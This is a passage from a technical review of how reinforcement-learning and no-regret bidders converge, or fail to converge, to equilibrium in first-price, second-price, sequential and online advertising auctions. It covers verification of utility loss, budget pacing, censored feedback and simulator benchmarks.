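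When all bidders are alike, Pieroth and colleagues train one network that bids for everyone, so the learner plays against copies of itself. Each update must still treat the copies as fixed. If both bidders in Auction A bid a fraction *s* of their values, each earns (1 − *s*)/3 on average, which is highest when both bid zero. An update that accounted for how the new weights change the copies' bids would therefore teach the bidders to collude. With the copies held fixed, the gradient is (1 − 2*s*)/(3*s*), which is positive when *s* is below one half and negative when it is above, so the bidders move towards the equilibrium at *s* = 1/2.

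### Learning that goes round in circles

Even with exact gradients, the updates may never settle. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. When the second player leans towards heads, the first shifts towards heads too, which makes the second shift towards tails, and so on. The two strategies circle around the equilibrium, in which both players choose heads half the time. Their average over many rounds can still be close to the equilibrium.

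Naboulsi found such cycles in takeover auctions with five possible company values and six possible bids, where bidders were scored by the difference between their profits. Under PPO's final policies, each bidder could still gain an average of 0.052 by switching to a best response. Averaging the policies from the second half of training reduced this gain to 0.021. Averaging the network's weights instead, which is possible in games too large for a table, reduced it to 0.026. Another policy gradient method, run with too high a learning rate, ended in a cycle where the gain was about 0.40.

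Replacing gradient steps with exact best responses can also go wrong. Suppose both bidders in Auction A start by bidding a quarter of their values, on a grid with steps of 0.01. The best response is to bid half one's value but never more than 0.25, so everyone with a value above one half bids 0.25. For about 70 per cent of values, the best response to that is to bid 0.26 and win for certain rather than bid half the value. At the next iteration, the best response for most values is to bid 0.27. The cluster of bids rises by one step per iteration instead of spreading out towards the equilibrium.

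In fictitious play, each bidder responds to the average of its rivals' past strategies, which dampens such swings. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) uses a version in which bidders take turns moving their bids towards the best response. The paper notes that fictitious play is not guaranteed to converge in first-price auctions in general, and relies instead on numerical evidence from Heymann and Mertikopoulos, who found that it converged in a wide range of first-price auctions with correlated values.

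### What theory rules out

In some auctions, no known method can find an equilibrium efficiently. Pieroth and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Cai and Papadimitriou about second-price auctions that sell several items at once to bidders who care about which combination they win. Finding an equilibrium in these auctions is NP-hard, meaning an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient solution. Finding an approximate equilibrium is also NP-hard, and so is checking whether given strategies are one.

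Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved in 2021 that approximating an equilibrium of a single-item first-price auction is PPAD-hard, which places it among problems that always have a solution but no known efficient method for finding it. Their proof lets bidders disagree about the distribution of each other's values, whereas auction theory usually assumes that they agree. The result describes the worst case as auctions grow, so some methods may still work on the small auctions that economists usually study.

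Kohring (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Computation of Market Equilibria*, observes that the known conditions guaranteeing convergence rarely hold outside textbook cases such as two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

### What learning without regret guarantees

A bidder has no regret if, over a long run of auctions, it earns on average at least as much as it would have earned with the best fixed bid for each of its values. Many simple algorithms achieve this against any rivals, but it is a weak requirement.

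Suppose that both bidders in a first-price auction always value the item at 1. In equilibrium they both bid 1 and earn nothing. Now suppose that their bids rise and fall together: in each auction both bid the same random number *x*, and a coin toss decides who wins. Let *x* be at most *b* with probability 0.368/(1 − *b*), for every *b* from 0 to 0.632. This means that *x* is exactly zero 36.8 per cent of the time. Each bidder then earns 0.368 on average. A bidder who always bid some fixed *b* instead would win with probability 0.368/(1 − *b*) and gain 1 − *b*, which again comes to 0.368. Neither bidder has any regret, yet the seller receives 0.264 on average instead of 1. (The exact figures are 1/e and 1 − 2/e.)

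Game theorists call such a pattern a coarse correlated equilibrium. If all bidders learn without regret, their average play approaches the set of these patterns, which includes the ordinary equilibrium but may also include many others. The bidders don't need to communicate, because their algorithms react to the same past auctions.

Ahunbay and Bichler (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, worked out when the ordinary equilibrium is the only Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium in auctions with random values. In all-pay auctions, where losers pay their bids too, it is the only one for practically any distribution of values, provided all bidders use the same increasing strategy. In first-price auctions, their proof also needs the cumulative distribution of values to be strictly concave, which means high values are rarer than low ones. A bell-shaped distribution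 fails this condition. When the condition fails, bidders may be able to profit from bidding the same low amount.

Two bidders who both bid zero share the item and earn *v*/2 each, where *v* is their own value. To see whether this is tempting, compare it with winning for certain at the equilibrium bid:

- If high values are more common than low ones, with density 2*v*, the equilibrium bid is 2*v*/3. Winning at that price earns *v*/3, which is less than *v*/2.
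- If low values are more common, with cumulative distribution √*v*, the equilibrium bid is *v*/3. Winning earns 2*v*/3, which is more than *v*/2.
- If values are uniform, as in Auction A, the two are equal.

The theorem therefore narrowly excludes Auction A. But in Ahunbay and Bichler's numerical experiments, the worst pattern for uniform values still moved towards the equilibrium as the grid became finer. The proof would also cover other distributions if the learners were limited to strategies in which a higher value always leads to a higher bid, but Ahunbay and Bichler know of no algorithm with this restriction.

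### What gradient learners add

Learners that follow the gradient satisfy a stricter condition than having no regret, which rules out only gains from switching to one fixed bid. In the example where both bidders always have a value of 1, a bidder with no regret could still do much better by reacting to *x*. When both are about to bid 0.20, a bid of 0.21 wins for certain and earns 0.79 instead of 0.40. The condition in Bürgermeister also rules out gains from certain ways of moving probability between bids, which correspond to the steps that a gradient learner can take. The rate at which probability moves from bid *x* to bid *y* may differ from the rate at which it moves back only by the difference between two fixed scores, one for each bid. The average play of learners that follow exact gradients ends up among the patterns that meet this condition.

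Bürgermeister used linear programming to find the surviving pattern furthest from equilibrium when two bidders have values with density 2*v*, a case where having no regret does not guarantee equilibrium. The mean squared distance was roughly a tenth of the grid step, so it shrank as the grid became finer. With steps of 0.05 it was 0.005, so a typical bid could still be about 0.07 from its equilibrium level. The programme took 20 seconds at that step size and 11 minutes with steps of 1/30, and it became numerically unstable on finer grids. For distributions concentrated more heavily near the highest value, the set of surviving patterns shrank slowly. The evidence for this trend is numerical, and it has not yet been proved.

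These results concern average play. *The Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games* (Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the strategies themselves converge. The standard conditions for this convergence fail in first-price auctions. Second-price auctions satisfy one of them, the Minty condition, which requires that the gradient never point away from the equilibrium.

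Gradient training can move a strategy with two straight pieces away from equilibrium. Suppose both bidders in Auction A bid 0.8 times their value up to a value of 0.5, then add 0.2 for each unit of value above that. In equilibrium, both slopes are 0.5. The paper's formulas give a gradient of +0.156 for the first slope and +0.125 for the second. The second slope moves towards 0.5, but the first moves away from it faster, so the strategy as a whole moves further from equilibrium. The first slope rises even though bidders with low values already bid too much, because a steeper first piece also raises every high-value bid. Those bids all lie between 0.4 and 0.5, where a small raise beats many more of the rival's possible bids.

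Despite the detour, a two-piece strategy converges to the equilibrium from any starting point. Bichler and colleagues proved this by hand using a Lyapunov function, a quantity that shrinks continuously along the path. Theirs is a weighted distance from the equilibrium, 10 × (first slope − 0.5)² + 26 × (second slope − 0.5)². They found suitable functions by computer for three and four pieces. For each number of pieces up to 16, they also ran gradient ascent from 100 random starting points, and the distance always fell, though slowly for strategies with many pieces. The proof covers two bidders who have uniformly distributed values, share one strategy and follow exact gradients. None of these results covers an auction with several rounds.

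### Sequential sales with known equilibria

For auctions with several rounds, the evidence comes from experiments. Pieroth and colleagues tested first-price and second-price auctions that sold one, two or four items in sequence, with one more bidder than items. They trained each version ten times, for 10,000 updates each time, using almost the same settings for all versions.

The table gives averages over the ten runs. "Distance" is the root-mean-square difference between the learned bids and the equilibrium bids, averaged over the rounds. "Shortfall" is how much less the learned strategy earns than the equilibrium strategy when all rivals play the equilibrium. "Verified loss" is the estimated gain from switching to a best response while the rivals keep using the learned strategy.

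| Rule | Items | Distance: REINFORCE | Distance: PPO | Shortfall: REINFORCE | Shortfall: PPO | Verified loss: REINFORCE | Verified loss: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 1 | 0.0060 | 0.0047 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| First-price | 2 | 0.0098 | 0.0054 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 | 0.0013 | 0.0003 |
| First-price | 4 | 0.0110 | 0.0056 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | −0.0005 | −0.0016 |
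| Second-price | 1 | 0.0091 | 0.0063 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Second-price | 2 | 0.0075 | 0.0068 | 0.0001 | −0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0020 |
| Second-price | 4 | 0.0140 | 0.0072 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 | 0.0050 | 0.0039 |

PPO came closer to the equilibrium than REINFORCE in every row. The largest verified loss, 0.0050, is 1.5 per cent of the equilibrium payoff of 1/3 in that auction. The negative entries are estimation errors, since no bidder can lose by switching to a true best response.

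### The equilibrium that self-play chose

The shared network forces all bidders to use the same strategy. When Pieroth and colleagues gave each of three bidders its own network in the two-item second-price sale, the bidders consistently learned different strategies, under both REINFORCE and PPO. In round one, two bid more than half their value, the symmetric equilibrium bid, and the third bid less. In round two, all three bid truthfully. The verified losses were between 0.0005 and 0.0009, and Pieroth and colleagues knew of no earlier report of such an equilibrium.

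A reader can check an exact equilibrium of this kind by hand. Suppose that in round one bidder 3 always bids zero and bidders 1 and 2 with value *v* bid *v* − *v*²/2, and that everyone bids truthfully in round two.

- If bidder 1 loses to bidder 2, it meets bidder 3 in round two and earns *v*²/2 on average. If it wins, it pays bidder 2's bid and earns *v* − *y* + *y*²/2, where *y* is bidder 2's value. Winning is better exactly when *y* is below *v*, and with this strategy bidder 1 wins in exactly those cases.
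- Bidder 3 does better by losing. Let *M* be the higher of the other two values. If bidder 3's own value *v* is above *M*, winning round one earns *v* − *M* + *M*²/2, while losing it and winning round two earns *v* − *M*/2 on average, which is more. If *v* is below *M*, winning round one is an even worse choice.

All three bidders earn 1/4 on average, as they do in the symmetric equilibrium. In the experiment, the low bidder earned 0.2476 and the other two 0.2466.

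The payoffs may explain why training left the symmetric equilibrium. There, a bidder who lowers its round-one bid loses nothing, because it can expect the same price in round two. It has no incentive to raise its bid again, and once it has dropped, the other two gain by bidding more. Under the first-price rule, a bidder who lowers its round-one bid loses nothing only if it also uses the announced price in round two, so an early downward drift reduces its payoff. This probably explains why Pieroth and colleagues saw no such split in first-price sales.

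This result would look like a failure if the bids were only compared with the textbook formula. In the exact version, bidder 3's round-one bids have a root-mean-square distance of 0.29 from the symmetric equilibrium, about 40 times the distances in the table. Showing that the result is also an equilibrium requires a search for profitable deviations.

### Training against best responses

Some methods build that search into training. Huang and colleagues train bidders to reduce the distance between their current strategy and the best response to it, and prove that this distance limits how far the bidders can be from an equilibrium. The limit holds in Auction A because payoffs are nearly flat around the best bid, so a bidder whose strategy is close to the best response can lose only a little.

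*ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) covers games with continuous actions in general. Its first method trains the players' strategy networks to reduce what a deviator could gain, while training deviator networks to increase it. Its second method keeps several candidate deviators per player and updates the strategies against the best of them, which makes it less likely that a weakness is missed because one deviator was poorly trained. Both methods did better than earlier ones on several continuous games.

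Naboulsi compared nine methods on takeover auctions, and several of them rely on best responses. PSRO (policy-space response oracles) repeatedly solves the game restricted to a collection of strategies, then expands the collection with a best response to the solution. NFSP (neural fictitious self-play) trains one network to respond to rivals and another to imitate the bidder's own average past behaviour. The table shows how much each bidder could still gain on average by switching to a best response after training, in an auction where the company is worth the same to both bidders and in one with independent private values.

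| Method | Common value | Private values |
|---|---|---|
| CFR (regret table) | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| PSRO with exact best responses | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Magnetic mirror descent (table) | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| REINFORCE (table) | 0.076 | 0.060 |
| PPG | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| PPO | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Deep CFR | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| Generic deep policy gradient | 0.235 | 0.091 |
| NFSP | 0.508 | 0.283 |

In a longer run on the common-value auction, PSRO took 44 seconds to reach 0.005, and CFR took 69 seconds to reach 0.004. PPO took about 300 seconds and reached 0.016. PSRO did well partly because the game was small enough to compute best responses exactly. NFSP, which has to learn its best responses, did worst in both auctions.

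These numbers come from auctions scored by the difference in profits, which changes the equilibrium because each bidder also gains when its rival earns less. With this scoring, a bidder that already owned 40 per cent of the company bid 2.27 on average, compared with 2.03 for a bidder that owned none. When Naboulsi solved the same auction with each bidder maximising its own profit, the average bid hardly changed with the size of the stake. A bidder can therefore pass an exact test in the modified game and still bid wrongly in the real auction, where it maximises its own profit.

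### Why a failed search proves little

To test whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium, we have to search for a better strategy for each bidder. In small games with a finite list of bids, a computer can check every strategy, as d'Eon and colleagues did for most of their clock auctions. With continuous values and bids, a strategy assigns a bid to each of infinitely many combinations of value and history, so any search covers only some of the possible strategies. The largest gain it finds is therefore a lower bound on the utility loss, which is the most a bidder could gain by switching strategies.

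Research on learned auctions shows how low that bound can be. In these auctions, a neural network sets the winners and prices and is trained to make truthful bidding nearly optimal. Researchers measure success by regret, which here means the most a bidder could gain by misreporting its values if it knew all the other bids. They usually search for the best misreport by starting from random ones and improving each by gradient steps. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) repeated this search with different settings for several published auctions.

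With three bidders and ten items, one auction had a regret of 0.005 under its designers' settings and 0.144 under another paper's settings. For a second auction, increasing the number of gradient steps from 100 to 2,000 raised the measured regret from 0.00014 to 0.0047. With five bidders, a search with 1,000 starting points and 2,000 steps took 217 hours.

You et al. shorten the search by first finding the best misreport for each item separately, with the other items reported truthfully. The largest gain from these misreports is a lower bound on what the bidder can gain by misreporting, so a search that returns less has missed the best misreport. They use the single-item misreports as starting points for the gradient steps, which cuts the search to a few hours in large auctions.

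A trained opponent has the same limitation. Naboulsi measured it by mixing an equilibrium strategy with random bids to create policies whose true weakness is known. In the small common-value auction, the trained opponent found an average gain of 0.903 when the true figure was 0.900, 0.039 when it was 0.043, and only 0.011 when it was 0.020. When each bidder had three estimates of the company's worth instead of one, the opponent found 0.157 out of 0.184, but only 0.028 out of 0.05.

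### Why noise can make an equilibrium look wrong

Estimates of utility loss can also be too high. Suppose the learner in Auction A has a value of 0.5 and already makes the best bid, 0.25, which earns 0.125 on average. A tester tries the nine bids from 0.21 to 0.29 in 1,000 separate auctions each and picks the one with the highest average. Each average has a standard error of about 0.004, so the highest of the nine tends to be too high by chance, at about 0.130. The tester reports a utility loss of 0.005 when the true loss is zero. Trying more bids makes the error worse, because a high average is then more likely to occur by chance.

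The tester can remove the bias by playing the chosen bid in fresh auctions and using the new average. Another bid may be better, though, so the result is again a lower bound on average. Repeating the whole test with new random numbers doesn't remove the bias, because each repetition picks the highest average, which tends to be too high. So the small variation between runs that Pieroth and colleagues report for the second-price sales doesn't show that the verified losses are accurate.

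### A verifier for several rounds

Pieroth and colleagues' verifier divides values, prices and bids into 64 levels each and tests only strategies that make the same bid throughout each cell of the resulting grid. It simulates about two million auctions against the learned strategies to estimate how much each grid strategy would earn. The estimated utility loss is the highest of these estimates minus what the learned strategy earns.

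This creates two errors with opposite signs:

- The *discretisation error* makes the loss look too small, because the true best response may fall between the grid points. In Auction A it is at most about 0.0003 with 64 levels, since payoffs are nearly flat around the best bid.
- The *simulation error* makes the loss look too large, because the verifier takes the highest of many noisy estimates.

Pieroth and colleagues tested the verifier on Auction B with every rival playing the equilibrium, a case in which the true loss is zero. The verifier greatly overstated the loss when it used few simulated auctions. With many, its estimate fell slightly below zero, and on finer grids it was still negative but closer to zero. The negative losses in the four-item first-price sales probably have the same cause.

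They also prove that, with enough simulations and a fine enough grid, the estimate is at least as large as the true gain from any smooth deviation. A smooth (Lipschitz continuous) strategy is one where a change in what a bidder sees changes its bid by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The rivals' strategies must also be smooth, or the grid can miss a large gain. In the paper's example, a rival responds favourably only if the first player chooses exactly √2. No grid of fractions contains √2, however fine the grid, so the verifier never finds the deviation.

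The theorem also requires payoffs that change continuously with the bids. In an auction, a bidder's payoff jumps when the bidder goes from losing to winning, and so does the information the bidder receives. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the auctions in the table, where the evidence for the verifier comes from the tests. More generally, Kohring cautions that a finer grid does not always approximate the continuous game better.

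The number of rounds limits the method, because each added round multiplies the number of situations to check. On one graphics processor, checking a two-round game takes about two minutes, while checking a similar four-round game takes about five hours.

The verifier tests for Nash equilibrium by averaging over everything that can happen in play, so a strategy can pass even if it bids badly after prices that never occur. Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken's bound covers every type and history, but it assumes that types are independent.

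Pieroth and colleagues could therefore examine auctions that the bound excludes. In one, three risk-averse bidders compete in two second-price rounds. The item is worth the same unknown amount to everyone, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each bidder receives an estimate drawn uniformly between 0 and twice that amount. The learned strategies bid much more in round two than in round one. A bidder who loses round one learns that the winner had a higher estimate, so the item is probably worth more than the loser thought. The verified losses were between 0.0015 and 0.0019 for different levels of risk aversion, with a standard deviation of about 0.0012 between runs. No formula exists for this equilibrium, so these estimated losses are the only evidence that the strategies are close to it.

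### Small losses and distant bids

Even an exact utility loss of nearly zero allows bids that are far from equilibrium, for two reasons.

A bidder's expected payoff changes little near its best bid. If both bidders in Auction A bid 0.39 times their values, or both bid 0.61 times their values, neither could raise its expected payoff by more than about 5 per cent by switching to a best response, whatever its value. The seller receives 0.26 on average in the first case and 0.41 in the second, compared with 0.33 in the exact equilibrium. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* compares two equilibria to show how much the predicted outcome depends on which near-best response the bidders choose. It computes the first in the usual way. For the second, each bidder may choose any bid that earns at least 95 per cent of the best payoff, and the solver picks the one that leads to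 the lowest total value.

Mistakes at values that rarely win also barely change the average loss. In the first-price auction with ten bidders, suppose one bidder bids zero whenever its value is below one half, instead of bidding nine tenths of its value. Its ex ante loss is 0.0000044, or 0.05 per cent of its expected payoff, but its bids are a root-mean-square distance of 0.18 from the equilibrium. Training hardly corrects such bids, and a verifier that measures the average loss will not detect them.

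The reverse can happen when a rival's bid is predictable. Against a rival who always bids 0.40, a bidder with a value of 0.8 earns 0.39 by bidding 0.41 and nothing by bidding 0.39.

Pieroth and colleagues therefore report both the loss and the distance from the equilibrium when they know the equilibrium. In auctions with no known equilibrium, they can estimate only the loss. A prediction of the seller's revenue in those auctions can be quite inaccurate even when the loss is small.

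## What changes when values are drawn afresh for every sale?

In Auction B, a bidder keeps its value until the sale ends, so bidders can learn about the remaining rivals from the first price. In online advertising, a bidder's value can change with every sale. When someone opens a web page, an exchange auctions the advertising space within milliseconds. Each sale covers one *impression*, a single showing of one advertisement to one person. An advertiser's value for an impression depends on who the person is and what they are looking at, and its rivals often change from one sale to the next.

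The closest small model is Auction A repeated many times, with new values for both bidders in each sale. Suppose a truthful rival wins one sale and the exchange announces its bid of 0.2. That price gives the learner one more example of how high rivals bid, but no information about the rival's value in the next sale. With 100 possible values, the learner still has 100 information states in the thousandth sale.

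The learner doesn't have to model its rivals separately, because only the highest rival bid affects its payoff. For example, if nine rivals bid truthfully and their values are independent and uniform on [0, 1], the highest of their bids is below *b* with probability *b*⁹. A learner that estimates the distribution of the highest rival bid does not need to know how many rivals it has or who they are.

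Rewards are as noisy as before, so telling a bid of 0.24 from one of 0.25 in Auction A still takes about 3.2 million separate sales per bid. But advertising offers many sales. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, estimate from traffic figures that the New York Times website alone sells over 25 million impressions a day, although each advertiser wants only a fraction of them.

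### Budgets link the sales

An advertiser usually has a fixed budget for a campaign, so money spent on one impression can't be spent on the next. Suppose a learner enters a long run of second-price sales against one truthful rival, with a budget that averages 1/24 per sale. If it bids its value, it pays 1/6 per sale on average and runs out of money after a quarter of the sales. It gains an average of 1/6 in each of those, or 1/24 per sale over the whole run. If it bids half its value, it pays an average of 1/24 per sale, so the budget lasts. It then gains 1/8 per sale, three times as much, because it buys only impressions worth at least twice their price.

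Bidding one's value is therefore no longer the best strategy, even in a second-price sale. The best fraction of its value for the bidder to bid depends on the distribution of prices, which it has to learn. The bidder also needs memory again, this time to track its own spending. With 100 values, 100 levels of remaining budget and 1,000 sales, there are 10 million information states. This number grows in proportion to the number of sales, whereas the number of possible price histories grows exponentially.

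Advertising platforms usually reduce the problem to adjusting one number, a method called *pacing*. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) simulates one version, in which the bidder divides every value by 1 + μ. The bidder raises μ, which lowers its later bids, when it pays more in a sale than its average budget per sale, and lowers μ when it pays less. In the example above, μ would settle near 1.

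### What a bidder sees after each sale

How quickly a bidder learns the distribution of rival bids depends on what the exchange reveals. After a first-price sale, the exchange may tell everyone the highest rival bid, announce only the winning bid, or tell each bidder only whether it won. With the first two kinds of feedback, a learner can keep its regret, the total shortfall against the best fixed bidding rule, on the order of √*T* over *T* sales. Balseiro and colleagues showed that the best possible rate with win-or-lose feedback is *T*^(2/3).

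Even a learner that sees every rival bid cannot do better than √*T* in general. Suppose its value is always 1, it wins ties, and the rival bids 0 half the time and 0.5 the other half. Bidding 0 wins half the sales and gains 1 each time, while bidding 0.5 wins every sale and gains 0.5, so both earn 0.5 on average. If the rival instead bids 0 in 50.1 per cent of sales, bidding 0 is better by 0.001 per sale. Detecting this difference takes about a million sales, and a learner that chose the wrong bid throughout would by then have earned about 1,000 less, which is the square root of the number of sales.

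Learning from win-or-lose feedback is slower because the learner has to test each bid separately. Suppose its value is again 1, and the highest rival bid is at most *b* with probability 0.368/(1 − *b*), for *b* from 0 to 0.632. Every bid in that range then earns 0.368 on average. Suppose instead that the rivals who would have bid between 0.30 and 0.31 all bid exactly 0.30. A bid just above 0.30 then earns 0.373, and bids outside that interval earn the same as before. A learner that knows only whether it won needs about 17,000 sales to detect the difference at one bid. The full range contains 63 intervals of this width, so testing them all takes about a million sales.

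A learner that sees the rival bids would notice a bid of exactly 0.30 about once in 130 sales. Announcing only the winning bid reveals nearly as much, because the learner can bid close to zero and see the rival's bid whenever it loses. More generally, a learner that always plays the lowest bid that might still be best collects evidence about every higher bid.

In second-price advertising auctions, the winner sees the price, but a loser often learns only that the price was above its own bid. Statisticians call these records of lost sales *censored*, and ignoring them makes prices look too low. Suppose 30 per cent of prices are low, 35 per cent are medium and 35 per cent are high. A bidder enters 200 sales. In half of them it bids enough to win only at low prices, and in the other half it bids enough to win at medium prices too. It sees about 60 low prices and 35 medium ones. If it counts only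 these, it will estimate that about 63 per cent of prices are low and none are high.

*Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, corrects this. To estimate how common each price level is, the bidder counts only the sales where its bid was high enough to reveal a price at that level. All 200 sales could have revealed a low price, and 60 of them, or 30 per cent, did. Of the 100 sales with the higher bid, 70 did not have a low price, and 35 of those had a medium one. So half of the remaining 70 per cent of prices are medium and half are high, which is correct. The method cannot estimate how prices are spread above the bidder's highest bid. It also gives wrong estimates if the bidder bids more for impressions that its rivals want more too, unless the bidder estimates prices separately for different kinds of impression.

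### Explicit models of the rivals

Du, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2019), in *Infer Your Enemies and Know Yourself*, built this correction into a reinforcement learner. They trained a neural network on censored records to predict the price distribution for each impression. The learner's critic then valued a bid only at prices below it, weighting each price by its predicted probability.

Du and colleagues tested the learner in simulated second-price sales, using impressions from the logs of the Chinese advertising company iPinYou. Its two rivals always bid in proportion to the predicted chance of a click. Budgets were reset every 1,000 sales. With a budget of an eighth of what the impressions had originally cost, the price model raised clicks in three campaigns by 107 to 164 per cent. With a budget of a quarter of the original cost, clicks changed by +266, +3 and −5 per cent. They explain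 that, in the campaigns with little or no gain, the learner could already win most impressions without the model, so it saw nearly every price.

Three competing learners settled after about 200 periods of 1,000 sales without the price model and within 100 periods with it. A deliberately uninformative price model made the results more variable, so the benefit came from the model's accuracy and not just from the extra input.

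Mahfouz, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *On the Importance of Opponent Modeling in Auction Markets*, studied an easier case, in which the auctioneer revealed all bids after each of 50 first-price sales. Eight of the ten bidders drew their bids at random from fixed distributions. The other two learned by REINFORCE and had the same value, higher than anyone else's. One of them also estimated the other bidders' policies from their past bids and chose its best response to them. It won 58.2 per cent of the sales, the other learner won 34.5 per cent, and the eight random bidders together won 7.3 per cent.

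This evidence is weaker than it looks because the paper reports the share of sales won, not profit, and a bidder can win more sales by bidding too much. The values also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment does not show how well such a model works when they change.

A model also goes out of date as rivals change their policies. A learner can use only recent sales, but then it has less data to average out the noise. Suppose a bid wins about half the time, and its win rate drifts by one percentage point per 1,000 sales. The most accurate simple average uses roughly the last 1,700 sales and is typically off by about 1.5 points. Some of Rawat's learners similarly discount old data, so their estimates are based on roughly the last 1,000 sales.

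### Simple learners that settle on low bids

Outdated estimates can also make all the bidders bid too little. Banchio and Skrzypacz let two Q-learning programs bid against each other in a million sales and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Both bidders always valued the item at 1, so their types were not random. They could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each program's only memory of past sales was one estimate per bid of the immediate reward plus discounted future rewards. It usually played the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tried a random one.

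In equilibrium, both bidders bid 0.95. The programs reached this equilibrium in second-price sales, where the seller received 0.95 per sale on average, compared with only 0.24 in first-price sales. A check with 100 million sales, in which the programs never stopped trying random bids, gave similar results.

Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the low bids to the way the programs return to them. Suppose both bid 0.20. Each wins half the sales and earns 0.40 per sale on average. One then tries 0.25, wins every time, earns 0.75 and keeps bidding 0.25. The other stops winning, experiments, and eventually bids 0.25 too, so each now earns 0.375. But the programs update only the estimate for the bid they have just played, so their estimates for 0.20 can still reflect when that bid earned more. Both go back to 0.20, and the cycle starts again.

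In a first-price sale, a bidder who outbids its rival by a wide margin gains by lowering its bid to just above the rival's. In a second-price sale it doesn't, because its own bid does not set the price. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations. The outcomes barely changed when they allowed the programs to try only neighbouring bids. When they started both programs at 0.40, second-price bids rose back to the top and first-price bids stayed low.

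The low bids disappeared when the auctioneer told each bidder the lowest bid that would have won. The programs could then update their estimates for all bids after every sale. Once the rival bids 0.25, the estimate for 0.20 falls quickly, because that bid would have earned nothing. Google began giving advertisers this information in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions to the first-price rule.

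### Do random values weaken the effect?

Random values should make it harder to settle on a low bid, because a rival whose value changes also bids at many levels. They can also help learners in second-price sales. Suppose one bidder's value is always 0.8 and the other's is always 0.5. The lower-value bidder keeps losing, so it gets no reward for raising its bid to 0.5. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) describes earlier work in which such a bidder ends up bidding strictly below its value. With new values in each sale, every bid sometimes decides who wins. The paper cites a 2021 proof that certain no-regret learners then bid truthfully in second-price sales and reach the equilibrium in first-price sales.

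Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low bids with fixed values, but found that these bids depend on the programs' settings. In the original experiment, the estimates started far above any achievable reward and the discount factor was 0.99. The programs bid close to the equilibrium when the discount factor was lowered to 0.25, or when the estimates started at zero and the rate of random bids stayed constant. A Q-learning program also reached the equilibrium against a rival using Exp3, an algorithm that divides each reward by the probability of choosing the bid that earned it and then makes well-rewarded bids more likely.

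One experiment with random values simulated three bidders in 10 million sales, with a separate Exp3 learner for each of 21 possible values. The bids and the seller's revenue came close to the equilibrium. But Exp3 bidders had also reached the equilibrium with fixed values, so this result does not show that randomness removes the low bids.

*Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (Chen, Nabi and Siniscalchi, 2023) also drew new values for every sale. It used EXP3-IX, a variant of Exp3 that learns only from its own reward, and Hedge, which also learns from what every other bid would have earned. The table gives the seller's average revenue after training, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

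| Bidders | Rule | EXP3-IX (1,000,000 sales) | Hedge (400,000 sales) | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | first-price | 0.347 | 0.320 | 0.333 |
| 2 | second-price | 0.335 | 0.326 | 0.333 |
| 10 | first-price | 0.780 | 0.831 | 0.818 |
| 10 | second-price | 0.772 | 0.833 | 0.818 |

With ten bidders, EXP3-IX fell about 5 per cent short of the equilibrium. The shortfall was similar under both rules, so the first-price effect that Banchio and Skrzypacz found is unlikely to be the cause. A more likely cause is that bidders who rarely win and see only their own rewards learn slowly.

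Rawat's experiments come closest to testing the effect of redrawn values with Q-learning. With fixed values, revenue averaged 0.819 in first-price sales and 0.813 in second-price sales across many combinations of settings. Going from two to four bidders raised revenue by 21 per cent. Rawat then gave the bidders new random signals in each sale. A bidder's value was its own signal, or a mixture in which its rivals' signals counted for up to half. The table shows the average revenues implied by Rawat's estimated effects, next to the equilibrium revenue without a bid grid.

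| Bidders | First-price | Second-price | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

In Rawat's runs with two bidders, the number Banchio and Skrzypacz used, revenue was above the equilibrium under both rules. With four bidders, first-price revenue was about 17 per cent below it. Random values therefore do not guarantee equilibrium revenue. The cause of the shortfall is unclear. The runs lasted only 100,000 sales, a hundredth as many as in the experiment with 21 values, so the bidders may not have finished learning. Rawat also started all estimates at zero, which by itself can prevent low bids when values are fixed.

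Real advertising lies between the two models. In an example from Bichler and colleagues, two luxury car makers compete for readers interested in expensive cars, and each maker's value for such readers may hardly change from sale to sale.

Low bids can also be an equilibrium when bidders maximise something other than profit. Firms that bid on behalf of advertisers often maximise return on investment, which is profit divided by the amount spent. With three bidders, uniform values and a minimum price of 0.05, a profit-maximising bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.53 in a first-price equilibrium, while one that maximises return on investment bids 0.41. In second-price sales, both bid their values. Bichler and colleagues found that first-price sales therefore bring in less revenue than second-price sales from bidders who maximise return on investment, even without collusion. In Rawat's simulations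 of bidders that pace a budget, by contrast, first-price sales earned more.

### Test environments

Researchers now compare bidding methods on shared simulators, three of which Patard and colleagues describe. AuctionGym simulates first- and second-price advertising sales in which an impression's value depends only on its current context. AuctionNet comes from a 2024 competition run with Alibaba and tests bidders that must keep the cost of each customer action below a limit. BAT combines a simulator with records of 11 million auctions on the Avito platform and tests budget pacing. In all three, winning one impression does not change what the next is worth to the bidder.

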